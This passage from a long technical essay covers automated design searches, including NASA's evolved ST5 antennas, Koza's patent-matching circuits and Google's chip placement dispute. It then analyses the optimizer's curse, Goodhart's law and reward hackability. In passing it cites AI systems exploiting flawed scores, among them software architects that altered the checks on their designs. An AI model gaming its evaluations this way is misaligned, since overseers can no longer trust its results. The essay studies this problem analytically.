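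Two further requirements made the problem hard. One limited the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna joins its cable. If the ratio is S, the reflected share of the power is ((S − 1)/(S + 1))². The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, so at most 0.8 percent of the power could be reflected when transmitting and 4 percent when receiving.

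The other requirement concerned gain, which compares an antenna's signal in a given direction with that of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Gain is measured here in dBic, a decibel scale for waves whose electric field rotates as they travel. It had to be at least 0 dBic, which means a signal at least as strong as the imaginary antenna's, everywhere between 40 and 80 degrees from the real antenna's axis.

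Lohn and colleagues chose the general form, a wire antenna with four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The search designed one arm, and the software copied it to make the other three. They ran two evolutionary algorithms. In the first, a candidate was a short program of commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", and an arm could branch. In the second, a candidate was a list of coordinates for an unbranched arm, with 12 numbers for an arm of four segments.

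The first algorithm minimised a product of three factors:

F = VSWR factor × gain factor × outlier factor

The VSWR factor, for which lower scores were better, rewarded improvement beyond the requirement. It multiplied the receiving and transmitting ratios after adding twice any excess over 1.25 to the receiving ratio and twice any excess over 1.15 to the transmitting ratio. An antenna exactly at the required limits, 1.5 for receiving and 1.2 for transmitting, therefore scored 2.0 × 1.3 = 2.6. An antenna with a ratio of 1.1 at both frequencies scored 1.21, and reducing either ratio further did not improve the score.

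For the gain factor, the program sampled about 800 directions and added up the shortfalls below 0.5 dBic, which was half a decibel above the required minimum to allow for simulation errors. The gain factor was 1 plus a tenth of that total. The outlier factor was 1 plus a tenth of the number of directions below the required minimum. If ten directions have a gain of −0.5 dBic and all the others reach 0.5 dBic, the shortfalls add up to 10, so each factor is 2 and together they multiply the score by 4. A single direction at −9.5 dBic has the same total shortfall but multiplies the score by only 2.2. The formula therefore penalizes many shallow dips more than one deep dip with the same total shortfall, although the requirement set a minimum for every direction and did not distinguish between the two cases.

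This algorithm also evaluated each candidate several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thickness, and used the worst result as its score. The aim was to find antennas that would still work if they were made imperfectly. The resulting antennas also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, which was not a requirement.

The second algorithm's objective was simpler. It added up the squared shortfalls below 3 dBic at the two frequencies and left VSWR out altogether.

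### From simulation to the test chamber

At these frequencies the satellite is 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, and simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long. The program therefore treated it as an infinite flat sheet of metal during the search. Lohn and colleagues then checked the winners in two ways the search had not used. They analysed the antennas on a sheet of the same size and shape as the satellite's top, and had the best antenna from each algorithm built.

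Engineers measured the antennas at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues describe the branched antenna, ST5-3-10, as fully compliant, although they report that its measured VSWR was slightly over the limit. They attribute this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the VSWR would be within the limit after proper matching. The explanation is plausible, but they based their claim of compliance with this one requirement on a prediction.

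The shape was unlike anything an expert was likely to draw. The program that described it used up to a dozen turning commands in a row where two would have been enough. The extra commands did no harm, because the workshop needed only the final positions of the wires.

A contractor had meanwhile designed an antenna by conventional methods, so there was a rare opportunity for a direct comparison. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University produced a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound around a common axis. Descriptions of the result vary, although largely the same people wrote them:

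- In 2003, Lohn and colleagues wrote that the helix did not strictly meet the required gain pattern but performed well and was acceptable to the mission's managers.
- In a 2004 entry for an award, Lohn, Hornby and Linden stated that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements and theirs did.
- Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, called the two evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix.
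- Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, reported that both had outperformed it.

Part of the explanation is that the teams aimed at different targets, and each antenna did better by its own team's standard. Besides the required pattern, the managers had issued a desired one, which rose from 0 dBic at 40 degrees to 4 dBic at 90. With the managers' consent, the contractor designed for the desired pattern. The team that used the branching search aimed only for 0.5 dBic everywhere.

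After the launch, Linden, Hornby and colleagues reported a comparison that depends less on the choice of target. On a mock-up of the satellite, two helices achieved an efficiency of 38 percent, a helix with an evolved antenna 80 percent, and two evolved antennas 93 percent. If these are shares of the transmitter's power, the two evolved antennas radiated 2.4 times as much as the two helices. At least some of the measurements used an evolved antenna other than the one that flew, so the figures are better evidence about the approach than about the flight hardware. The team also estimated that reaching a first prototype took three person-months for the evolved design and five for the helix. The evolved design needed no phasing circuit.

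### A different orbit

The satellites were meant to follow a long elliptical orbit reaching about 35,000 km above the Earth. While ST5-3-10 was undergoing flight qualification tests, the mission switched to a launch vehicle that would leave the satellites in a much lower orbit (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005, *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*).

The Earth appears about 18 degrees across from 35,000 km and about 120 degrees across from 1,000 km, a height chosen here for illustration. A ground station can therefore appear in many more directions from the lower height. The mission added a requirement for a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of the antenna's axis.

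No four-armed antenna of this type could meet the new specification. Along the axis, the four arms contribute equal signals pointing in directions 90 degrees apart, and these cancel. The first specification did not cover that region, so the search could use a symmetry that left a gap in coverage there. ST5-3-10 itself had not changed and would still have passed all the original tests.

The team changed more than the target values, as the table shows.

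| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain, 40 to 80° from the axis | At least 0 dBic | At least 0 dBic |
| Required gain, 0 to 40° | None | At least −5 dBic |
| Number of arms | Four | One |
| Branches | Allowed in one algorithm | Excluded, because they were hard to make precisely |
| Third factor in the score | Number of directions below the minimum | Unevenness of the gain around the axis |

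The last change was needed because the satellites turned about 40 times a minute. If an antenna is stronger on one side, the signal at a ground station rises and falls every second and a half. Four identical arms produce a pattern that repeats every quarter turn, but a single crooked wire has no built-in symmetry, so the score had to account for evenness.

The new gain penalty also had a weight for each angle. In the higher frequency band, the target was 2 dBic and the floor 0 dBic. Each decibel of shortfall counted once above the floor and three times below it, so a gain of −1 dBic would give a penalty of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The weight was 3 at 50 degrees from the axis and 0.4 at 20 degrees, which would make the weighted penalties 15 and 2. The search therefore aimed for gain well above the new requirement near the axis but sacrificed little gain at other angles to reach that target.

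*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, records that the team produced new designs and built and tested two prototypes within a month. One of them, ST5-33-142-7, passed its tests in the Goddard chamber and flew on 22 March 2006. Three copies, the first evolved hardware in space, operated until 30 June. The three satellites had two antennas each, and the bibliography entry for Hornby and colleagues notes that NASA also flew the conventional type. Each satellite therefore presumably carried one antenna of each type, the combination that reached 80 percent on the mock-up.

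Linden and colleagues present the quick redesign as an advantage of evolution, and it probably was, though nobody reports how long the contractor would have taken. They call the changes to their system minimal, which may be true in lines of code, but somebody had to realise that four arms could never work, that branches were causing problems in the workshop, and that a spinning satellite needs an even pattern. Adding a term to the score and rerunning the old search would have failed, because none of the antennas it could produce were acceptable.

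An automated search produces a design without an explanation, which matters when a requirement changes. A contractor who had chosen four arms could have explained why and said under what conditions the choice would stop making sense. Here the engineers had imposed the symmetry and knew what it implied. If the search had produced the symmetry unprompted, the engineers might have found the hole along the axis only when someone measured there.

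### A relay antenna and a misprinted formula

The same group then designed an antenna element for TDRS-C, a communications satellite that would carry an array of 46 elements. The specification required two types, one that only received and one that also transmitted. The search found a single design that met both sets of requirements, which would simplify manufacture and testing.

This search was much longer, with about 150 evolutionary runs that each tried up to 50,000 candidates. The team then refined the best antenna from each run with a simpler method, which makes random changes and keeps the improvements, and refined the best 23 of those again. The total could have reached almost 25 million simulated antennas. Most of the final 23 came very close to the specification, and one exceeded it. The team checked that one with more accurate software, tuned it slightly, built it and tested it.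 The measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The mission's managers would decide whether to fly it.

The required gain along the axis was 15 dBic, but Linden and colleagues set the target in the score at 15.25 because "simulation is never completely accurate". They describe a score that rewards gain up to this target, whereas their printed formula rewards only gain beyond it. The formula contains the term min(0, 15.25 − g), where g is the gain, and the search minimises the total. At a gain of 14 the term is zero, so falling short carries no penalty. At 17 it is −1.75, which rewards the excess. Replacing "min" with "max" gives the behaviour they describe. The antenna came out as intended, so the printed formula is presumably a misprint and not the code they ran, but anyone who copied it from the paper would have a misspecified objective.

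### Circuits that repeated patents

John Koza, who did much to develop genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, judged automated designs by comparing them with what people had already achieved. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010), a result counts as human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria. It may match or improve on a patented invention, or deserve a patent itself. It may equal a published scientific result, an entry in an expert archive, the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, or something experts considered an achievement when it first appeared. It may also be publishable in its own right, solve a problem of "indisputable difficulty", or hold its own in a competition against people or their programs.

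Koza lists 76 such results. In 31 of them, the search duplicated the function of a patented invention, infringed a patent or produced something patentable. Two of the 31 were new inventions, both involving controllers, the devices that keep a machine at a set speed or temperature.

One such search designed a low-pass filter, which lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high-frequency ones. The best circuit in the random first generation had a single capacitor connecting the signal to ground, which filtered the signal a little. The final circuit had seven sections, each with an inductor in series and a capacitor to ground, and infringed a patent that George Campbell had obtained in 1917.

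The rediscovery of Campbell's ladder was reassuring because the design had been in use for decades and its weaknesses were well known. Only rediscoveries offer this reassurance, and they were the exception. Koza describes six circuits that matched the functions of patents issued in 2000 and 2001, and six lens systems that matched older and newer optical patents. Only one design in each group infringed. The others either used the principle of the invention in a different arrangement or solved the problem in another way.

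Koza sensibly explains that a patent is one solution among many, and that nothing in the search favors the one a person thought of. He adds that the score generally leaves out some of the inventor's considerations, conscious or not. This matters to anyone who wants to build the circuit, because the inventor may have rejected the simpler arrangement when it overheated or when a supplier could not hold the tolerance, and the patent need not mention it.

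None of the eight criteria for a "human-competitive" result requires anyone to build the design. Most of the computing time behind the 76 results went into simulators, and a circuit that matches a patent in simulation has had only its simulated behaviour verified. The list includes the ST5 antenna and GenProg, which won the field's annual gold award in 2009, although most of its patches in the 2012 trial proved wrong. The award recognised earlier work and a new idea, but the "human-competitive" label is clearly a poor guide to whether a design is ready to use.

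The criteria also leave room for interpretation. One requires a long-standing problem with a succession of better human solutions. The ST5 entry claimed to meet it on the grounds that the contractor had won a competitive bid and then missed the requirements, but such a history exists only for antenna design in general, not for the antenna of one particular satellite.

Koza's designs were easier to review because his searches worked with descriptions engineers already use, such as a list of components and their connections for a circuit, or a table of surfaces and glasses for a lens. An engineer can read the winning design and load it into a different simulator.

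### Layouts drawn one pixel at a time

At tens of gigahertz, the metal on a chip connects the components, and its shape also determines how waves split, combine and reflect. Designers usually choose a known shape and adjust its dimensions, but newer methods do not start from one. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, which described its method in *Nature Communications* in 2024, divides the area into small squares and uses a program to select which ones to fill with metal. A grid of 16 by 16 squares, for example, would allow 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷.

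Simulating the electromagnetic field for each candidate would take too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict how a layout scatters waves and used it to search for designs. This is inverse design, which starts from the wanted behaviour and works back to a shape. The search takes minutes. The group had some of the resulting wireless circuits made and measured them. The layouts look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional ones. He has also said that the program sometimes produces layouts that do not work, which human designers still have to correct.

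Photonic chips, which guide light instead of electric current, have a longer record of inverse design. In 2015 Alexander Piggott, Jelena Vučković and colleagues at Stanford reported a silicon device 2.8 micrometres square that sends two infrared wavelengths down different paths. Its pattern of holes does not resemble any textbook component. The team made several of the devices and measured a loss of about 2 decibels, which means roughly 63 percent of the light took the intended path. Less than 8 percent took the wrong one.

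These shapes may be impossible to interpret, but they are much easier to check than Thompson's tone circuit. A passive metal or silicon structure responds in proportion to its input, and earlier signals affect its output only through a brief echo. If it has four connections, ten quantities measured at each frequency fully describe its effect on a signal. These are four reflections and six transmissions, and each transmission is the same in both directions. An engineer who has measured them across the band can predict the response to any combination of inputs without knowing why a particular square is filled. The amplifier attached to such a structure is harder to check, because transistors respond differently to strong and weak signals and their behavior changes with temperature.

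Because the neural network is a surrogate, the finished layout still needs a full field simulation, and a fabricated sample settles the matter.

### Quantum experiments that seemed impossible

In some cases people worked out why a strange design succeeded. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna described Melvin, a program they wrote to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked. The program combined standard optical parts at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and kept the set-ups that produced a state the physicists wanted. It then removed any parts that made no difference. Dharna and colleagues cite this line of work as a case in which researchers at first dismissed computer-proposed experiments as impossible and later confirmed them.

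One of the ideas concerned where photons come from. Certain crystals, lit by a laser, occasionally emit two photons at once. An example setup has four crystals and four paths, a, b, c and d, each ending at a detector. The first crystal sends its pair into paths a and b, the second into c and d, the third into a and c, and the fourth into b and d. Two crystals share each path, and they are aligned so exactly that nobody could tell which one a photon came from.

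Now suppose that two pairs are emitted and each detector registers one photon. The pairs must have come from the first and second crystals together, or from the third and fourth. Any other combination would put two photons in one path and none in another. Quantum mechanics requires adding the two possibilities when nothing can distinguish them. If the first two crystals emit photons in a state called 0 and the other two in a state called 1, the result is

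|0000⟩ + |1111⟩

The design produces a four-photon entangled state from photon pairs that were not entangled to begin with. Physicists were used to creating such states by making photons meet at a beam splitter, a partly reflecting mirror, but this set-up has none.

Krenn and colleagues published the technique in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity", and wrote that they had discovered it by analysing the program's output. They then found a simple way to work out the resulting quantum states by hand. A physicist draws each path as a point and each crystal as a line between two points. Each set of lines that touches every point exactly once adds one term to the quantum state. With four points there are three such sets (ab with cd, ac with bd, ad with bc), so six crystals can produce a state with three terms.

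This solution was unexpected but valid. Once people understood its principle, they could also judge a new set-up of the same type without trusting the program that proposed it, and could design others themselves. No one drew a comparable principle from the ST5 antenna, so each new mission would need its own search and measurements.

More recently, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, and that these made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on the company's Willow quantum processor.

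### Search in commercial chip design

The chips in question here are Google's TPUs, processors built for machine learning. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of such a chip, mostly memories, in under six hours, and that the layouts were as good as or better than those of human experts. A full evaluation of a layout is slow, so the program learned from a quick estimate:

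cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are weights.

In a critical assessment published in 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and tested the method on designs that others could examine. Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually found layouts that scored better than those from Google's method. The group also found that the quick estimate was a poor guide to the chip's final quality, which would undermine any method that relied on it. Igor Markov, another critic, argued that the original paper had left out too much for anyone to verify its comparisons.

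Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not run the method as published: it had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon, and tested on older chip technologies. They pointed out that Google had used the method's layouts in several generations of TPUs. *Nature* added a cautionary note to the paper in 2023 and removed it the following year, when the authors published an addendum.

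Working TPUs are strong evidence that the layouts were sound, since no company manufactures a processor from a layout that fails its electrical and timing checks. But nobody made the same chips from the alternatives' layouts, so the TPUs are weak evidence that the method beats the alternatives. The San Diego tests compared the method with alternatives directly, but they used a version that its inventors disown. A fair trial would give each method the same chips, the same amount of computing and the same earlier designs to learn from, and would judge the methods by their finished layouts instead of the quick estimate.

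Rearranging a chip's blocks doesn't change its logic, so a poor arrangement makes the chip slower or larger but doesn't make it compute wrong answers. Changing the logic is riskier because it can introduce such errors. Google first reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a change of this kind, rewriting part of an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices to remove some unnecessary bits. Engineers confirmed that the new version still computed the same function. Google also disclosed that the software that converts circuit code into gates would have made the same improvement on its own.

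The company's 2026 announcement gives less detail. Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that it was built into the next TPUs, and Google DeepMind adds that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing them. The announcement does not give the size of the improvement, explain what was counterintuitive about the circuit, describe how it was checked or make clear whether it is the circuit from 2025. Google has good reason to check thoroughly, since an arithmetic error would be repeated in every chip with the circuit, but outsiders have to trust that it did.

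### The designs nobody hears about

Automated searches in antenna design, photonics and quantum optics have produced designs that looked wrong to experts, but measurements confirmed that they worked. An engineer who rejected every unfamiliar design would have missed all of them.

These designs don't show how often a strange design is sound, because each had to pass a review before anyone heard of it. When the review is strict, the success rate of the designs that pass mostly reflects the review. As a hypothetical example, suppose a search produces 1,000 strange designs, of which 100 are sound, and reviewers accept 95 percent of the sound ones and 1 percent of the rest. They approve 95 sound designs and 9 bad ones, so 91 percent of the designs in use are sound. If 500 of the 1,000 had been sound, the figure would be 99 percent. The search produces five times as many sound designs in the second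 case, but the success rate of the designs in use is similar.

Reviewing designs also takes so long that good ones, as well as bad ones, can go unnoticed. In MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001), Koza was asked when his experiments would produce inventions nobody had thought of. "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it," he replied, explaining that an expert would have to evaluate tens of thousands of surviving designs to find them. At ten minutes each, 20,000 designs would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. Koza's searches for patented functions avoided this problem because he knew what to look for.

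The antenna work comes closest to providing a count of successes and failures. The group built at least five evolved antennas, two for the first ST5 requirements, two for the second and one for TDRS-C. It reports no failures except a VSWR reading that it blamed on the test equipment. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. The designs were also heavily selected before they were built, and the TDRS-C antenna was the only one of 23 finalists to exceed its specification in simulation. The simulators were good too, since engineers had used the main one for decades and a bent wire in empty space is close to the best case for a simulator.

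## Why longer search finds more evaluation errors

The search that produced the TDRS-C antenna simulated up to 25 million candidates. When a search picks the highest of so many scores, that score is usually too high, even if the simulator is right on average, because errors that raise a candidate's score help it get picked. A longer search makes the error in the winning score larger. It can also lead to a worse design, depending on the kind of errors the simulator makes.

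### The winner's error

Suppose that

score = true value + error

where the true value is how good the design would be in use, and each candidate's error averages zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the highest score should still expect disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

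score(w) − value(w) ≥ score(w) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because no candidate is worth more than b, and the right-hand one because no candidate scores more than w. The choice of b does not depend on the scores, so its error averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero unless the best design always wins. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

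If the alternatives are equally good and have independent normal errors, the winning score is on average too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three alternatives and by 1.54 with ten. The excess shrinks when the alternatives differ in value, because the best one then wins more often. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and errors of standard deviation 1, it is 0.54. Smith and Winkler's original paper incorrectly gave 0.22. In their published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation model.

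Errors do less damage when all designs share them. Suppose two designs are equally good and each score is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, the higher score is too high three times out of four and exceeds the true value by half a unit on average. If both scores always err in the same direction, the average excess is zero. A simulator that overstates every antenna's gain by the same amount still ranks the best antenna first.

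### A thousand candidates or a million

Suppose the true values of random candidates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. True value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of that variance, so a candidate with score s has a true value of 0.8s on average. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.86.

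| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | Highest true value among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 4.86 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million increases both the winner's error and its true value by half. The longer search therefore gives a better design, but an engineer who expected a value of 5.4 would get about 4.4.

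Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with prior knowledge about how values and errors vary. Here that means multiplying every score by 0.8, which corrects the forecast without changing the choice because every score is equally reliable. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a design that scores 3.5 in a crude simulator, with an error of standard deviation 1, is worth 1.75 on average, while one that scores 3.0 in the better simulator is worth 2.4. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know where to get the distributions of values and errors.

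### One bug in ten thousand

Suppose the evaluation in the same example also has a rare bug. One random candidate in 10,000 triggers it and gets a perfect score, higher than any design can get without it. Good and bad designs are equally likely to trigger the bug, so the designs that do have an average true value of 0. The probability that n random trials include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

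| Candidates | Probability of finding the bug | Winner's average true value without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The average true value of the returned design peaks at about 1,000 candidates. After 100,000, the search almost certainly returns a design that scores perfectly but is no better than one picked at random.

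A guided search, which builds on its best candidates, can find the bug much sooner than random sampling. Suppose the bug requires four independent features, each present in one random candidate in ten. All four occur together in one candidate in 10,000, so random sampling takes 10,000 trials on average. If each feature also raises the score a little by itself, a guided search can collect them one at a time. If one altered copy in ten gains the next feature, the search needs about ten trials per feature, or about 40 in all. Sims's twitching swimmers could be improved step by step in this way. Guidance would help little if the bug had no effect until all four features were present.

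Flynn's genetic circuits provide some evidence that feedback matters. When language models received the simulator's score and revised their designs, average regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. When a program instead picked the highest-scoring of several independent proposals, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Haiku 4.5 and stayed at about 0.88 for Opus 4.5 as the number of proposals grew. But those runs started so close to the maximum of 1 that regret had little room to rise.

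### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Economists and AI researchers discuss these problems under the name Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

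In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the example with normally distributed errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The ST5 antenna team allowed for it by aiming half a decibel above the required gain.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches designs unlike those on which people checked the score, as in Punch's search for carbon cages. The scoring formula may be a simplification accurate only for ordinary designs, or the underlying behaviour may change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a weak search may show no sign of the breakdown.

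Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Krcah's motionless tower is an example, since a high centre of gravity accompanies a jump but does not cause one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may rise with length, and selecting for that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

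Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and responds to the measure. An evolutionary algorithm has no such goals, so this variant fits few of the older cases. The closest match is Wang and Liu's software architects, which changed the calculations meant to check their designs.

The four mechanisms need different remedies. Multiplying scores by 0.8 corrects a regressional error, but it would leave Krcah's tower in first place.

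### When a score can be gamed

An imperfect score would still be safe if it never ranked a worse design above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when such a score is possible in reinforcement learning. They call a score hackable if it ranks some policy A above another policy B while the true objective ranks B above A.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It sometimes rates two plans equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two clean rooms.

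Unhackable scores are rare when a policy can vary continuously. Suppose a design has two adjustable dimensions, x and y, and its true value is x + y, but its score is x + 1.1y. If the search lowers x by 1.05 and raises y by 1, the score rises by 0.05 while the true value falls by 0.05, so the score is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever a set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, a score that is not constant must either be hackable or rank all the policies exactly as the true objective does. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

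If the set of policies is finite, some imperfect but unhackable score exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. Even for an FPGA, which has a finite number of configurations, this result doesn't show an engineer which score is safe or whether the score already in use is.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis from faulty objectives to faulty simulators. If small adjustments are possible in every direction and the simulator ranks policies even slightly differently from reality, some pair of policies comes out in the wrong order. The paper also calculates when the simulator cannot make a large mistake of this kind. Let the reward for each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability the simulator gives to any outcome of a step. Suppose the engineer wants to rule out any case where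 the simulator prefers one policy by more than one unit of reward and reality prefers the other by more than one unit. For that tolerance, the paper's formula simplifies to

longest safe horizon = 1 + 1/√δ

where the horizon is roughly the number of future steps that count. With δ = 0.01 it is 11 steps, and with δ = 0.0001 it is 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore takes a simulator a hundred times as accurate.

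These theorems prove that a misleading pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and note that in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, optimising a faulty objective led to hacking in only five of nine cases. In some other experiments they cite, the true reward rose with the score for a while and then collapsed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition of hacking, limited to scores that correlate with the true objective, to separate reasonable scores from unrelated ones.

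### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal errors have a light tail. About one in 32,000 exceeds four standard deviations, but fewer than one in a thousand trillion exceeds eight. In a heavy-tailed power law, errors twice as large might be only four times rarer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of further selection depends on the tail of the error distribution. They mostly assumed that errors are independent of true value. With normal errors, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates approaches zero extremely slowly. The winner's true value can keep rising as this happens, as the earlier example shows.

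They also considered true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with exponential errors, which have a heavier tail than normal errors. If the average error is 0.1, the average true value of the selected designs levels off at 0.9 as the required score rises. Once the required score is above 1, every design needs a positive error to reach it. Raising the requirement further then eliminates the same fraction of good and bad designs, so the proportions among those selected stay the same.

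If errors follow a power law, further selection makes the chosen designs worse. Suppose true values again lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. To score more than 2, a design worth 1 needs an error above 1, which is certain. A design worth 0 needs an error above 2, which has a probability of 1/4, so the good design is four times as likely to pass. If the required score is 11, the probabilities are 1/100 and 1/121, and the good design is only 21 percent more likely to pass. At 101, it is 2 percent more likely. Designs that pass a very strict test are therefore hardly better, on average, than designs chosen at random.

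A high correlation between score and true value does not rule this out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. In the example with normal errors, the correlation is only 0.89, yet picking one design in a million works well. A correlation measured on ordinary designs is weak evidence of how well the score tracks true value among the extreme designs a search will pick.

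*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results as showing that optimisation stays useful while true values have a heavier tail than the errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as the errors' tail grows relatively heavier.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For normal distributions, their result for very high scores is

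average true value = score × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, this gives the factor of 0.8 used above. They considered only cases where a is larger than b, so the factor is always positive. If the errors vary more than the true values and poor designs get the largest ones, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and a higher score means a worse design even though nothing has a heavy tail.

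Their other example combines a heavy tail with large errors that occur mostly in poor designs. The true value of the selected designs then falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, because in their model an extreme error then requires an even worse design. Simulator exploits often have this kind of dependence. For example, a heap of atoms in one place scores well because it is physically absurd.

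### From the models to real searches

Real searches break several of these assumptions. An evolutionary algorithm tests related designs, which share many of their errors, so a million evaluations may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. This reduces the ordinary error in the winner's score. But related designs also inherit bugs, so once a buggy design wins, its descendants can take over the population.

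Engineers usually do not know how large the rare errors are or how often they occur. An engineer who builds 50 random designs can estimate the typical error well, but will probably see no sign of a bug that affects one design in 10,000. Physical limits expose some errors. An antenna cannot radiate more power than it receives, so a score that implies more must be wrong. Because such scores are bounded, the theorems about ever-higher scores do not strictly apply to them, but a search can still select a design whose score is wrong and just below the limit.

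The size of the design space matters less than the share of designs that the evaluation scores wrongly and how easily the search is led to them. Thompson's search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible configurations. Limits on true value also matter more than size. The normal model sets no limit on how much designs can improve, but a real bracket's weight can't fall below zero. As the best candidates approach such a limit, more of any further gain in score has to come from error.

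In these cases, the length of a search alone is a poor guide to whether it will find an evaluation error. Feldt's braking search found the overflow almost at once, while a far longer search for the TDRS-C antenna produced a design whose measurements largely matched its well-tested simulator.

### Keeping the search where the score is reliable

Engineers can constrain how a search pursues a higher score. Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone optimising rewards must restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation to prevent reward hacking.

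A constraint can greatly reduce the chance that a search finds a bug. Suppose a design rule excludes nine tenths of the buggy designs in the earlier example and half of the others. The buggy share falls to about one in 50,000, and the probability that 10,000 trials include a buggy design falls from 63 to 18 percent. If the excluded designs are no better than the rest, the rule does not sacrifice design quality. But whoever writes the rule has to know roughly where the bug is, as the tokamak team did when it removed the auxiliary coils.

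Using several objectives requires less knowledge of the fault. If a second simulator has an unrelated bug that is equally rare, only one candidate in 100 million triggers both, and a million random trials would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one. The search has to score each candidate by the lower of its two results, because a method that keeps the best candidate on each objective separately would also keep designs that exploit only one bug. The simulators' faults also have to be independent, which was not the case for Flynn's eight versions of one simulator, since all of them left out growth burden. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest further research on combining several imperfect measures.

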